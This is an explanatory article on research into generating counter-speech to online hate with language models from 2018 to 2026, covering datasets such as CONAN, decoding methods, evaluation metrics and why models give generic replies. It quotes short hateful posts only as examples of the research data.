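# Automatic generation of counter-speech with language models, 2018 to 2026

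## What counter-speech is and how a language model writes it

Counter-speech is a non-hostile reply to a hateful post, written to rebut the post, calm its author, or support the people it attacks. Non-governmental organisations (NGOs) in several countries train people to write such replies on social media. In 2018 researchers published collections of counter-speech from YouTube and Twitter, and since 2019 they have tried to generate it with language models, which are programs that produce text by predicting one word after another. Researchers first trained small networks from scratch, then used larger models already trained on general text, and now mostly give written instructions to general-purpose models. With all of these methods, many of the replies have been too vague to answer the post or have answered something its author never wrote.

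### Hate speech, and why organisations answer it

Definitions of hate speech vary in breadth. *CONAN* (Chung, Kuzmenko and colleagues, 2019) presents a corpus that much later research uses. It quotes UNESCO's definition, which covers expressions that advocate incitement to harm against people because of the group they belong to. The Council of Europe's *Recommendation CM/Rec(2022)16* (2022) also includes speech that denigrates people for characteristics such as religion, origin, disability or sexual orientation. "Every Muslim is a potential terrorist", a post from the CONAN corpus, denigrates a group but does not call for harm, so whether it counts as hate speech depends on the definition used.

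*NLP for Counterspeech against Hate*, a survey by Bonaldi, Chung and colleagues (2024), found that counter-speech is most commonly defined as non-aggressive feedback that uses credible evidence, factual arguments and alternative viewpoints. Many computational papers use "counter-narrative" to mean the same thing, although social scientists often keep that word for broader challenges to propaganda or a dominant view. A reply that disagrees with a hateful post doesn't qualify if it is hateful too. In one example from the survey, a post calls for the killing of all Jews and the reply proposes converting them to another religion instead. Insults don't qualify either. In response to "I hate Muslims. They should not exist", Chung and colleagues accept a reply that Muslims are human too and reject one that calls the author an idiot.

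Platforms usually deal with hate by deleting posts or suspending accounts, which exposes them to charges of censorship. Some of the posts they might delete are also lawful. The Council of Europe distinguishes speech that the law prohibits from speech that is harmful but not severe enough to restrict under the European Convention on Human Rights, and it recommends counter-speech among the responses to the latter. Much reported material also stays up. In November and December 2025, organisations across the European Union reported posts to five large platforms. *Monitoring Report 2026* (2026), from INACH, a network of organisations that work against online hate, gives removal rates for reports sent in as an ordinary user of 61.6% on TikTok, 60.4% on Facebook, 39.2% on Instagram and 26.9% on YouTube. The remaining cases were not all neglect, since the European Commission's *First results published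 under the revised Code of Conduct* (2026) records that every platform in the exercise except X disputed a significant share of the cases or classed them as errors.

A reply can also do things that deletion cannot. *Understanding Counterspeech for Online Harm Mitigation* (Chung, Abercrombie and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three audiences: the author of the post, the people it attacks, and the bystanders who read it. Counter-speakers aim at the bystanders more often than at the author, whose mind may be hard to change. The studies in that review disagree about how well counter-speech works. Replying to a post does not rule out removing it, and the Media Diversity Institute's *Stopping Hate*, a guide to answering hate on Twitter, tells readers to report the post before they answer it.

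The main reason to automate counter-speech is that writing it by hand is slow and tiring. The NGO operators who wrote the CONAN replies needed about eight minutes for each, and after three hours they were too tired to continue. In their 2024 review, Chung and colleagues recommend a suggestion tool in which the model drafts replies and a person decides what to post.

### Kinds of reply, and the rules operators follow

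Researchers sort replies by strategy, using a scheme that goes back to 2016 work on Twitter by Susan Benesch and colleagues. The examples in the table are shortened versions of replies that Chung and colleagues wrote to a single post, "Immigrants are invading and stealing our resources". The percentages come from the 2019 CONAN paper and are each strategy's share of the labels on its English replies.

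| Kind of reply | Example | Share in CONAN |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | Overall, migrants pay more into public finances than they draw out. | 38% |
| Denouncing | Stop with the racist slurs. | 19% |
| Pointing out contradiction | A bit rich, considering what the British Empire took from its colonies. | 16% |
| Counter-question | Do you object to all immigrants, or just the ones from poorer countries? | 12% |
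| Humour | Think of the Spanish on your next holiday in the Costa del Sol. | 8% |
| Positive tone | The health service could not run without immigrant staff. | 6% |
| Affiliation | I'm British too and life is hard, but immigrants didn't cost you your job. | 1% |
| Warning of consequences | Spreading hate is illegal. Expect the police at your door. | 0% |

The categories are blurry. More than half of the CONAN replies received two labels, and annotators agreed moderately before settling their differences (a kappa of 0.55, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). A reply labeled "facts" is also not necessarily true. *Multilingual Hate Speech Detection and Counterspeech Generation* (Safdari Fesaghandis and Maity, 2026) reprints a CONAN reply with that label which correctly states that slavery is older than Islam, but then makes the much more debatable claim that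 Muslims improved the conditions of slavery before the rest of the world did.

The denunciation and the warning in the table mention neither immigrants nor resources. They would fit hundreds of other posts equally well, so they are the easiest kinds to write without reading the post.

The three NGOs behind CONAN gave their operators much the same rules: avoid abuse, decide what effect you want before writing, use credible evidence, ask for clarification when a claim is confused, enlist influential supporters, and take care with sarcasm, which can antagonise. The Media Diversity Institute also advises challenging the message rather than the person, not working alone, and not replying to old posts or fringe accounts, since a reply may give them the attention they lack. Bonaldi and colleagues relay advice that a warning of consequences should never become a threat, and the line about the police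 comes close to one.

Only some of these rules concern the text of a reply. A model can write a polite reply that includes evidence, but most generation research does not address whether to reply, when, or with whose support.

### From a post to a reply

Stated formally, the task is this: given a post *c*, produce a reply *r*. A language model contributes a probability for every word that could come next, given the post and whatever part of the reply already exists. (Models actually work with tokens, which are words or pieces of words, but "word" will do.) For a reply of *T* words, multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of the whole:

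p(r|c) = p(r₁|c) × p(r₂|c, r₁) × … × p(r_T|c, r₁, …, r_T₋₁)

Training needs a corpus of pairs, each one a hateful post c with a human reply r. It adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside it, to maximise the sum of log p(r|c) over all the pairs. The logarithm turns the product of the word probabilities into a sum with one term per word, and it heavily penalises giving a low probability to the word the human wrote. A probability of 0.5 for that word lowers the sum by 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 lowers it by 4.6. The sum doesn't measure truth, courtesy or relevance, so the model learns these only so far as they help it predict what the people in the corpus wrote.

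Two of the three ways to build a model that writes counter-speech are training from scratch and fine-tuning. Training from scratch starts from random parameters, so the model has to learn both English and counter-speech from pairs of hateful posts and replies alone. Fine-tuning continues the training of a model that has already learned to predict general text, using the same kind of pairs. Tekiroğlu, Chung and Guerini (2020), in *Generating Counter Narratives against Online Hate Speech*, did both with 5,366 pairs from CONAN. The network they trained from scratch had six layers. The model they fine-tuned was the 345-million-parameter version of OpenAI's GPT-2, which had already trained on eight million web pages. They joined each post and its reply into one text and marked where each began and ended. To get a reply, they gave the model a new post and had it continue the text. After the reply,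 the model went on to generate further posts and replies.

Other systems use an encoder-decoder model trained with the same objective. One part of the network converts the post into an internal representation, and another part generates the reply from it.

The third way, prompting, does not change the model's parameters. The user writes an instruction and adds the post, and the model continues the text. This is called zero-shot prompting if the prompt contains no examples, and few-shot prompting if it contains a few example pairs. In the formula, the whole prompt is part of *c*. Most models that people prompt today are chat models, which developers have trained further to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer, so the way they write reflects training on much more than counter-speech.

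### Choosing the words

The model supplies only probabilities. A separate rule, the decoding method, picks the words, and the choice of rule can change the reply completely. Take the post "Every Muslim is a potential terrorist" and suppose that a model with a tiny vocabulary gives these (invented) probabilities for the first two words of a reply:

| First word | Probability | Second word, and its probability after the first |
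|---|---|---|
| Most | 0.40 | Muslims 0.30, terrorists 0.26, people 0.24, attacks 0.20 |
| Please | 0.35 | stop 0.90, show 0.10 |
| Every | 0.15 | Muslim 0.70, religion 0.30 |
| Terrorism | 0.07 | has 0.60, is 0.40 |
| Purple | 0.03 | is 1.00 |

Greedy choice takes the most probable word at each step. It picks "Most", then "Muslims", and the pair has a probability of 0.40 × 0.30 = 0.12.

Beam search keeps several unfinished replies and compares their total probabilities. With two beams, it keeps "Most" and "Please", extends both, and finds that "Please stop" has a probability of 0.35 × 0.90 = 0.315, well above that of "Most Muslims". It ends up with the emptier reply, even though it searches more thoroughly, because nearly all the probability after a stock opening goes to one continuation, while an opening with some content can continue in many ways that each get a small share. Tekiroğlu,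 Bonaldi and colleagues (2022), in *Using Pre-Trained Language Models for Producing Counter Narratives Against Hate Speech*, saw the same tendency in real output, where beam search with five beams favoured the "safest" sequences and produced vague, repetitive replies.

Alternatively, the system can remove unlikely words, such as "Purple", and draw at random from the rest in proportion to their probabilities. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable words. With k = 2, "Most" and "Please" remain, with rescaled probabilities of 0.53 and 0.47. This excludes "Every", even though it is the first word of the reply that an NGO operator actually wrote to this post.

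Nucleus sampling, also called top-p, keeps the smallest set of most probable words whose combined probability reaches a threshold p. With p = 0.85, the first step keeps three words, and "Every" now has about a one in six chance of being chosen. After "Please", the word "stop" passes the threshold by itself, but after "Most", all four words are needed to reach it. The set is larger when the probability is spread more evenly across words. The 2022 comparison used k = 40 and p = 0.92. With either kind of sampling, a second run on the same post may give a different reply.

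### Measures of a reply

Researchers score generated replies with several measures. The first four in this table compare a generated reply with a reference reply, which a person wrote to the same post.

| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| BLEU | The share of word sequences in the generated reply, usually up to four words long, that also occur in the reference, with a deduction if the reply is too short. |
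| ROUGE | Overlap that takes in how much of the reference reappears in the generated reply. The variant ROUGE-L uses the longest series of words that both contain in the same order, gaps allowed. |
| METEOR | Word-by-word matching that also accepts shared stems and synonyms, with a deduction where the matched words are scattered or out of order. |
| BERTScore | Closeness in meaning. A pre-trained model turns each word into a vector that depends on its context, and the score averages how near each word lies to its closest counterpart in the other text. |
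| Repetition rate | The proportion of distinct word sequences that occur more than once across a set of replies, averaged over windows of 1,000 words. Lower means more varied. |
| Novelty | One minus the overlap between a generated reply and the most similar reply in the training corpus, where overlap is the number of shared words divided by all the distinct words in the two. |
| Specificity | A human rating, often from 1 to 5, of how specific the reply's arguments are to the post. |

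Word overlap with a single reference can be a very poor measure of a reply's quality. The operator's reply to the post about potential terrorists was "Every Muslim is also a potential peacemaker, doctor, philanthropist... What's your point?" The reply "Most Muslims reject terrorism" would get a BLEU of zero because it shares no word with that reference, while a copy of the hateful post would share five of its six words. No corpus can contain every good answer, so researchers also ask people to rate the replies.

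### Generic and off-topic replies

The same post illustrates the two failures that recur throughout this history, generic replies and off-topic ones. The operator's reply uses the post's own word, "potential", to argue against its claim. "Please do not use such language" would be generic, because it fits almost any hateful post, whichever group it targets. "On the contrary, secularism allows every citizen to freely profess his faith" would be specific but off-topic. In CONAN it is a good answer to a post about the veil, but the post about terrorism made no claim about secularism.

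A reply can be specific to the group a post attacks without being specific to the post's claim. Chung and colleagues give "How can you say that about a faith of 1.6 billion people?" as an example of the short, generic replies common in counter-speech corpora. It identifies the right group but ignores the claim, so it would fit under any anti-Muslim post.

A rough way to tell a generic reply from an off-topic one is to move it to another post. A generic reply will still fit, while an off-topic one will fit some other post better than its own. The CONAN team checked their data in a similar way, asking three annotators whether each reply was clearly tied to the post it was paired with. The annotators said yes 85% of the time for 20 original pairs and 4% of the time for 50 pairs with a reply taken at random from another post, even though all the posts were about Islam. The samples are small,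 but the gap suggests that most of the operators' replies were tied to their own posts.

Two of the measures, novelty and repetition rate, don't capture that distinction because neither calculation includes the post. If someone shuffled all of CONAN's replies among its posts, nearly every pair would become off-topic, but novelty would not change and repetition rate would hardly change.

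## 2018 to 2019: the first corpora and the first trained systems

In 2018 and 2019, three teams collected pairs of hateful posts and replies. One team copied real replies from Twitter, another paid crowd workers to write replies, and the third asked trained NGO operators to write them. The team that paid crowd workers also trained three models on the pairs it collected.

### Where the pairs came from

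Mathew, Saha and colleagues (2018), a group at the Indian Institute of Technology in Kharagpur, labeled 13,924 comments on hateful YouTube videos for *Thou Shalt Not Hate* and found that 6,898 of them opposed the hatred. These comments respond to whole videos, so they cannot be paired with a written post. The group then turned to Twitter for pairs. For *Analyzing the hate and counter speech accounts on Twitter*, Mathew, Kumar and colleagues (2018) searched for tweets containing "I", an optional intensifier, "hate" or a synonym, and a target group, in that order, as in "I really despise white people". They found about 578,000 tweets, of which 13,321 had at least two replies. Annotators judged 558 of these 13,321 to be hateful. The 558 tweets had 1,711 direct replies, of which 1,290 were counter-speech. The study compared the accounts that posted the hateful tweets with those that posted the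 counter-speech, and did not generate any text.

Qian, Bethke and colleagues (2019), in *A Benchmark Dataset for Learning to Intervene in Online Hate Speech*, also used real posts but commissioned the replies. They took the 200 "hottest" submissions from each of ten Reddit forums known for toxicity, plus every post from October 2018 on Gab, a social network that many people joined after Twitter blocked them. They searched for hate keywords to find likely hate speech and rebuilt the conversation around each match. Three workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk then read each conversation, marked the hateful posts, and wrote a reply of at most 140 characters that might discourage the hate speech. A post counted as hateful if at least two of the three marked it, and the team kept a worker's reply only if the worker's marks agreed with the majority. In all, 926 workers contributed.

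| | Reddit | Gab |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 5,020 | 11,825 |
| Conversations with hate speech | 3,847 | 11,169 |
| Replies | 10,243 | 31,487 |
| Distinct replies | 7,641 | 21,747 |

The instructions warned workers against replies as general as "Please do not say that". By the counts in the table, about a quarter of the Reddit replies and nearly a third of the Gab replies were still duplicates. Qian and colleagues found that workers tended to use four strategies:

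- naming the offensive word and asking the author to stop using it ("The C word and language attacking gender is unacceptable");
- classifying the post as racist, sexist, homophobic and so on ("comprises homophobic hate, and as such is not permitted here");
- sympathising and then objecting ("I understand your frustration, but the term you have used is offensive");
- suggesting something the author could do ("you should do more research on how resources are allocated in this country").

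Most of this is about the poster's wording. Only the advice to do some research addresses what the poster claimed. Both kinds of reply appear in one conversation, in which a Reddit or Gab user wrote that Jews "infest everything". One worker answered, "Use of this language is not tolerated and it is uncalled for", which would fit nearly any post in the corpus. Another recommended reading about the Holocaust.

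Chung and colleagues built CONAN from posts and replies written by staff at Stop Hate UK, the Collectif Contre l'Islamophobie en France and the Italian section of Amnesty International. For each language, two trainers wrote around 50 short anti-Muslim texts that covered the usual arguments. Operators then wrote up to five replies to each text, in nine sessions of about three hours at their NGO's offices. Some also wrote hateful texts of their own and answered them. The researchers asked the operators to follow their intuition and not overthink, because a neural network learns little from a few perfect examples.

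At least 111 operators wrote 4,078 pairs of posts and replies: 1,288 in English, 1,719 in French and 1,071 in Italian. The pairs cover only 136 different posts in English, 62 in Italian and 50 in French, where the average post has 34 replies. Annotators then paraphrased every post twice, attached the original replies to the new wordings, and translated the French and Italian pairs into English. This brought the total to just over 15,000 pairs but added no new arguments. The paraphrased pairs are slightly worse than the originals. Raters found the reply clearly tied to the post in 74% of them, compared with 85% of the original pairs.

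Besides the kind of reply, CONAN's annotators labelled the sub-topic of each post, which the other two collections do not record. They agreed almost perfectly on the sub-topics (a kappa of 0.92), probably because the trainers had written such typical texts. The mix of sub-topics varies by country. Claims that Muslims oppress women account for 25% of the French labels but 4% of the English and Italian ones, while "Islamisation" accounts for 36% of the Italian labels and 11% of the English.

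The corpus also records each operator's gender, age band and education. In a small test with replies by eight operators, raters said they would use 47% of the replies written by someone of their own gender and 32% of the others. So even operators who follow the same guidelines don't write interchangeable replies.

### What each method gained and lost

| | Twitter crawl | Crowd workers | NGO operators (CONAN) |
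|---|---|---|---|
| Posts | Real, nearly all found by one template | Real, with the surrounding conversation | Invented, all anti-Muslim |
| Replies | Real, from ordinary users | Written to order by non-experts | Written to order by trained staff |
| Size | 1,290 pairs | 41,730 replies | 4,078 pairs, enlarged to about 15,000 |
| Main weakness | Many insults, and tweets disappear | Simple, repetitive arguments | Slow to produce, few distinct posts |

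Of the three, only the crawl records how people answer hate without being asked to. They often answer it badly, and Mathew and colleagues labeled 357 of the 1,290 Twitter replies as hostile. The "idiot" reply that Chung and colleagues reject as counter-speech is almost word for word a reply from this crawl, with the swearing toned down.

Real replies also depend on things outside the text. One tweet blamed a tragedy on letting too many Muslims into a country, and someone answered, "The guy was born in UK in 1995". That's a good reply if you know which attack they were discussing. A model trained only on the text of the two tweets doesn't have that information, and at best it learns that a birthplace and a year make a plausible answer. Another 145 of the replies contained images or videos, which a text model can't process.

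Tweet corpora also shrink over time. For copyright reasons, researchers usually publish tweet IDs instead of the text, so anyone who wants the corpus has to download each tweet again. *A Study on Bias Detection and Classification in Natural Language Processing* (2024), which analyzes three such datasets, traces most of the missing tweets to deletions and suspended accounts, both expected with hate speech. By the time CONAN came out in 2019, the crawl had already lost more than 60% of its pairs.

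That rate of loss is unusually high. Klubička and Fernández (2018), in *Examining a hate speech corpus for hate speech detection and popularity prediction*, found that only 4.35% of the tweets in another hate speech corpus were missing about a year after its release. At that rate, a corpus of tweet pairs would lose only about 8 or 9 pairs in every hundred, even though a pair is lost when either tweet is missing. Cost has also become an obstacle since Twitter changed the terms of its data service in 2023. *Implications of construction decisions in keyword-based networks* (2025) describes recovering tweets from their IDs as "prohibitively expensive" since then. Qian's corpora and CONAN avoid these problems because their publishers could release the full text.

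Invented posts also protect the operators. If Chung and colleagues had published real replies from NGO accounts, people who spread hate could have searched for the wording and found who wrote it. But invented posts are less realistic. *CrowdCounter* (2024), which introduces a later corpus of real posts, argues that a system built on synthetic hate speech cannot be deployed on actual platforms.

CONAN's own evidence on this point is mixed and does not support a claim as strong as "cannot be deployed." Chung and colleagues collected 100 real anti-Muslim tweets and had a search program choose an answer to each from the English replies by matching words, with rare words given more weight. Annotators agreed that 18% of the answers were very relevant, and the figure rose to 27% when the program could also match the paraphrases. Most of the tweets therefore did not get a closely fitting answer,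 but word matching is crude, and a trained model might do better with the same data.

Tekiroğlu and colleagues compared the three methods in 2020 and called the crawl "more a proof of concept than an actual dataset". They judged the operators' replies by far the best and most diverse, but thought that only crowd workers could supply as much text as neural networks need. Later researchers mostly chose quality over quantity. *Can NLP Tackle Hate Speech in the Real World?* (Dinkar, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 74 studies and found that close to half reused an existing dataset. Two thirds of those used some version of CONAN, including later ones that cover other target groups. But asking experts to write replies, the method that made CONAN good, was the least common way of obtaining them.

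### Qian's three systems

Qian and colleagues trained separate models from scratch on Reddit and Gab. In their version of p(r|c), *c* is a conversation rather than a single post. A conversation with three human replies became three training pairs with the same input.

**The encoder-decoder model** is the simplest of the three. Its layers consist of gated recurrent units (GRUs), which read a text one word at a time and keep a running summary of it as a list of numbers. The "gates" determine how much of the summary to overwrite at each word. The encoder has two GRU layers that read the conversation forwards and backwards. The decoder has two more, followed by a small three-layer network that turns the current summary into a probability for every possible next word. During training, the decoder always receives the previous word of the human-written response, even where it would have predicted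 a different one.

A **variational auto-encoder (VAE)** encodes a conversation as a probability distribution over a space of internal representations, whereas an ordinary encoder turns it into a single point in that space. Two extra layers calculate the mean and variance of this bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution, and the model draws a random point *z*, the latent variable, from it. The decoder writes the reply from *z*, so two draws for the same conversation can lead to different replies.

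The design for text comes from Bowman, Vilnis and colleagues (2015), in *Generating Sentences from a Continuous Space*, who trained a model to reproduce its own input. With a reply as the output, their objective becomes roughly:

average of log p(r|z) − w × KL(q(z|c) ‖ p(z))

The first term rewards the model for predicting the human reply. In the second term, q(z|c) is the distribution for this conversation, p(z) is a standard Gaussian shared by all conversations, and KL measures how much the two differ. This penalty keeps the regions close together, so that any likely *z* produces a plausible sentence.

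The simplest way to bring the penalty to zero is to give every conversation the same region, but then *z* contains no information about the conversation. The decoder can still write fluent sentences, because it also receives the words it has already written as input. Bowman and colleagues found that nearly all straightforward training runs ended this way. Their remedy, which Qian and colleagues adopted, is to start the weight *w* at zero and raise it gradually, so that the model learns to store information in *z* while the penalty still has little effect.

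**The reinforcement-learning model.** In reinforcement learning, a model produces a whole output, receives a score for it, and shifts its probabilities towards outputs that score well. Qian and colleagues adapted a method from Li, Monroe and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dialogue Generation*, who had two chatbots talk to each other and rewarded turns that were easy to answer, added something new and were coherent with what came before. A single reply to a hateful post has no later turns, so only the reward for coherence carried over:

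reward(c, r) = λ₁ log p(r|c) + λ₂ log p_back(c|r)

The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between the two terms. Training works like this:

1. An encoder-decoder model with the structure described above supplies p(r|c), the probability of the reply given the conversation.
2. A second encoder-decoder model trains on the same pairs in reverse. It reads a reply and predicts the conversation, which gives p_back(c|r).
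3. The forward model writes a reply, and the backward model scores how well the conversation could be guessed from it.
4. A small extra network estimates the average reward. If the reply scores above that baseline, training makes its words more probable, and if it scores below, less probable.

Ordinary next-word training handles the λ₁ term. Training adds the backward reward in stages, at first for only the last words of a reply and eventually for all of them, because a model trained on the reward alone from the start would produce mostly nonsense and learn little from its scores. Guessing an entire conversation from one short reply proved too hard for the backward model, so Qian and colleagues removed all non-hateful posts from this system's input. They tested the other two systems with and without that filter.

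### Why the backward term should help

The idea behind p_back came from ordinary chatbots. Li, Galley and colleagues (2015), in *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, trained an encoder-decoder model on film subtitles and asked it, "How old are you?" It gave "I don't know" a better score than "Twenty-five". A model that maximises p(r|c) favours replies that are common everywhere, so they proposed subtracting a penalty for being common:

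log p(r|c) − λ log p(r)

Here p(r) is the probability of the reply whatever the input. Bayes' theorem gives log p(r) = log p(r|c) + log p(c) − log p(c|r). Substituting this into the expression turns it into:

(1 − λ) log p(r|c) + λ log p(c|r) − λ log p(c)

The last term is the same for every candidate reply, so it can't affect which one scores highest. The remaining terms are Qian's reward, with λ₁ = 1 − λ and λ₂ = λ. Rewarding a reply that lets one guess the post is therefore mathematically the same as penalising a reply for being common.

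In an invented example with 1,000 equally frequent posts, "Please do not use such language" has a probability of 0.02 after every post. A reply about secularism has a probability of 0.002 after each of ten posts about the veil, and zero after the rest. For a post about the veil, the generic reply is ten times as likely under p(r|c) alone. But it is equally likely after all 1,000 posts, so its backward probability is 1 in 1,000, while the reply about secularism can follow only ten posts and has a backward probability of 1 in 10. With both weights at 0.5, the generic reply scores −5.4 and the specific one −4.3, so the specific one ranks higher.

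Li, Galley and colleagues tested the method on ordinary Twitter conversations. Re-ranking candidate replies using the backward probability raised BLEU from 4.31 to 5.22 and more than doubled the proportion of distinct word pairs in the output.

In counter-speech, the backward term rewards any clue to the post, whether or not the clue is part of an argument. Repeating the slur would raise p_back, and so would saying that the post is sexist. The term penalizes generic replies, but it doesn't particularly favor replies that answer the post's claim.

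### What the tests showed

Qian and colleagues compared the systems using the usual overlap scores and the judgments of Mechanical Turk workers. They sampled 450 conversations and gave each worker ten at a time, including one hidden attention check. For each conversation, the worker chose the system whose reply would best mitigate the hate speech. After the tenth, the worker also chose the system with the most varied replies. All the figures below are for the filtered input, and the percentages leave out ties.

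| | Encoder-decoder | VAE | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gab: BLEU | 15.0 | 12.4 | 14.5 |
| Gab: ROUGE-L | 34.2 | 32.8 | 33.1 |
| Gab: METEOR | 23.6 | 21.8 | 23.9 |
| Gab: chosen as most effective | 22.4% | 20.0% | 41.6% |
| Gab: chosen as most varied | 28.0% | 6.0% | 40.0% |
| Reddit: BLEU | 5.9 | 7.0 | 4.4 |
| Reddit: chosen as most effective | 31.1% | 26.0% | 30.0% |
| Reddit: chosen as most varied | 34.0% | 4.0% | 30.0% |

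The systems' overlap scores on the Gab data were nearly the same, but the raters chose the reinforcement-learning replies about twice as often as either alternative. Qian and colleagues concluded that the automatic scores hardly reflect quality, and indeed one fixed sentence repeated for every Gab conversation received a respectable METEOR score. The raters' judgments are better evidence, but they are still onlookers' guesses about which reply would work, since nobody showed the replies to the people who had written the posts.

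The advantage disappeared on Reddit. Qian and colleagues suggest that the training set was too small, with around 8,000 pairs, or 30% as many as the Gab set. That seems plausible, especially as the reinforcement-learning system must train two networks on those pairs, and a poor backward model would produce poor rewards. But this explanation remains a guess, because there are only two datasets and they also differ in post length.

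In a separate comparison of the systems' replies with human-written ones, raters chose the human replies as the most effective and most varied at least 70% of the time on both datasets. These human replies came from crowd workers rather than trained operators, and often used stock phrases.

The published examples suggest why. One post complained that feminists were making a fuss about "manspreading", which its author said makes no difference to the space available. The reinforcement-learning system replied that the post "denigrates sex and gender" and broke "our Community Guidelines". It identified the right group, as the backward term would encourage, but ignored the claim about space. The encoder-decoder model's reply to the same post was barely grammatical: "Using talking about someones character to describe a woman is insulting to hateful".

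The VAE's replies varied the least, which surprised Qian and colleagues because drawing *z* at random should increase variety. It answered a post containing a racial slur by saying that "the r-word" insults people with mental disabilities, and it gave this or a similar reply to a large part of the Gab test set. The reply is specific but off-topic for most of those posts. Qian and colleagues suspect the cause is the training data, in which insults about disability were the most common kind. The weakness that Bowman and colleagues described could have the same effect, because the decoder falls back on the most common training reply when *z* contains little information about the post.

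## Why the first systems gave the same reply to different posts

Qian and colleagues also tested a fixed reply, "Please do not use derogatory language", on every conversation in the Gab test set. It got a BLEU of 4.2, a ROUGE of 20.4 and a METEOR of 18.2. Although the reply was the same for every post, its ROUGE was 60% of the trained encoder-decoder model's and its METEOR was 77%. The gap in BLEU is wider, partly because BLEU penalizes short replies, and this one has six words while the human replies on Gab average about 17.

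The sentence scores this well because the crowd workers wrote so many versions of it. Any system can raise its score by producing phrases common to the workers' favourite strategies, whatever the post is about.

In *Generate, Prune, Select*, Zhu and Bhat (2021) trained an encoder-decoder model of the same design on the Gab pairs for 500 epochs (passes through the training data). BLEU peaked within the first few epochs, when the model answered every post with one of a handful of general replies, such as "Hi there, please refrain from using derogatory comments in the thread". With more training the replies grew more varied and BLEU fell, and both had settled by about 100 epochs. Anyone who uses BLEU to decide when to stop training therefore risks stopping when the replies are most generic. Zhu and Bhat suspect that Qian's published scores, which are higher than their own, come from a model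 trained for only a few epochs.

Frequent replies can also be off-topic. The misplaced rebukes about "the r-word" from Qian's variational auto-encoder could come from either the many insults about disability in the data or the model's design. But Zhu and Bhat's encoder-decoder model, which has no latent variable, answered a two-word sexist insult with "Use of the r-word is unacceptable in discourse", followed by a remark about people with mental disabilities. This single published example suggests that the data can cause the error even without a variational design.

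The model may produce both the generic replies and many of the off-topic ones because those replies were common in training. A common reply that mentions no group is generic, while one that mentions disabled people is off-topic under any post about someone else.

### How repetitive the human replies were

Tekiroğlu and colleagues took 100 pairs from each of the three early corpora and sorted the replies by type. They also calculated a repetition rate for each corpus.

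| | Twitter crawl | Crowd workers | NGO operators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Only denounces | 16 | 76 | 10 |
| Denounces and does something else | 0 | 10 | 9 |
| Any other type | 34 | 14 | 81 |
| Repetition rate | 3.16 | 4.83 | 2.72 |

Three quarters of the crowd workers' replies did nothing except denounce. The 14 in the last category were mostly simple too, and "All religions deserve tolerance" is typical of them. The operators' replies show nearly the reverse pattern. (The crawl looks worse here than in the labels of its own creators, who called 28% of its replies hostile, so the two teams probably drew the line in different places.)

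The repetition rate of 4.83 understates the problem. Crowd workers often gave the same reply to similar posts, and Tekiroğlu and colleagues removed those duplicates before they calculated the rate. The rate also measures only wording, so it treats "Any source?" and "Do you have a link?" as different because they share no words, although both ask for a source. The count of types in the table is therefore more informative than the repetition rate.

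Networks trained from scratch on these corpora repeated themselves even more than the people who wrote the replies. Tekiroğlu and colleagues' six-layer network had a repetition rate of 8.93 after training on the crowd workers' replies and 4.89 after training on CONAN. Each rate is about 1.8 times that of the training corpus. The comparison is rough because the corpus rates leave out duplicates, but it is consistent with models learning repetition from their corpus and something in the modelling adding more.

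### Why the most probable reply is a template

Part of that addition follows from the training objective, the sum of log p(r|c) over all pairs. Suppose that a post has ten human replies. Two of them are the same template, and the other eight are all different and all specific to the post. The part of the sum that concerns this post is:

2 log p(template) + log p(specific₁) + … + log p(specific₈)

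Because the probabilities cannot add up to more than 1, the sum of the log probabilities is largest when each reply's probability equals its share of the ten: 0.2 for the template and 0.1 for each specific reply. A perfectly trained model therefore matches the proportions in the corpus, with 80% of its probability on specific replies, but the template is still the most probable single reply. A decoding method that always returned the most probable reply would give the template every time, and greedy decoding and beam search both approximate that method.

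More generally, let a share ε of the replies be one template, and let the rest spread evenly over N specific replies. The template comes first when ε is larger than (1 − ε)/N, which simplifies to:

ε > 1/(N + 1)

With nine possible specific replies, the template has to make up more than 10% of the answers to be the most common one, but with 99 it needs just over 1%. The more good answers a post allows, the rarer a template can be and still be the most common answer. Counter-speech is prone to this problem because people can answer a hateful post with a fact, a joke or a question, each in many wordings.

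Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, make this argument for language models in general, using ten bad outputs instead of one template. If a sentence has 20 equally good translations, bad outputs must replace a third of the training examples before one of them becomes the most probable. If a scientific paper has 2¹⁰⁰ possible abstracts, replacing about 8 in every 10³⁰ examples is enough. They also searched for the single most probable output of real models. For LLaMA-7B, a model with seven billion parameters, that output was empty for 70.7% of 1,000 prompts. Most of the other prompts were factual questions with one right answer, as expected from the argument.

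An experiment with film subtitles by Li and colleagues shows the effect in conversation. Only 0.45% of the sentences in their training data contained "I don't know", but four stock sentences, two of which contain those words, made up 32% of their model's replies.

Decoding might seem to be the cause of the repeated replies. In *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, Eikema and Aziz (2020) conclude that faults in machine translation come from choosing the most probable output rather than from the likelihood objective. They found that translation models reproduce many statistics of their training data well, but that beam search strays from those statistics. They also found that the most probable translation holds so little of the total probability that it is almost arbitrary.

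Random sampling can solve only part of this problem for models trained on the crowd workers' corpora. It removes the template's extra advantage, but at best it restores the proportions of the training data, in which about three in four replies only denounce. Random samples from even a perfect model of these replies would be just as generic as the replies themselves. Sampling would help more with a model trained on the operators' replies, of which one in ten is pure denunciation.

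Another approach is to filter the training data. *Improving Neural Conversational Models with Entropy-Based Data Filtering* (2019) describes how an utterance with many different replies pushes a model towards an "average" of them, and how replies such as "I don't know" occur after many different utterances. It proposes deleting such pairs before training. Deleting replies that recur under many posts would suit Qian's corpora well, but it would be a mistake to delete posts with many different replies from CONAN, which is valuable because its answers to each post vary.

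Another explanation, from Jiang and de Rijke's *Why are Sequence-to-Sequence Models So Dull?* (2018), is that as a reply grows, the next word depends more on the words already written and less on the input. They plotted the probabilities that an encoder-decoder model assigned while it wrote generic replies and saw the highest probability rise with each word. This dependence on earlier words could explain the misplaced rebukes about disability. Once a reply has started with "Use of the", the rest of a very common sentence is likely to follow, whichever slur the post contained. However, they illustrated the rise with only two replies and did not test whether less confident models write more varied ones.

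### Subtracting what is common everywhere

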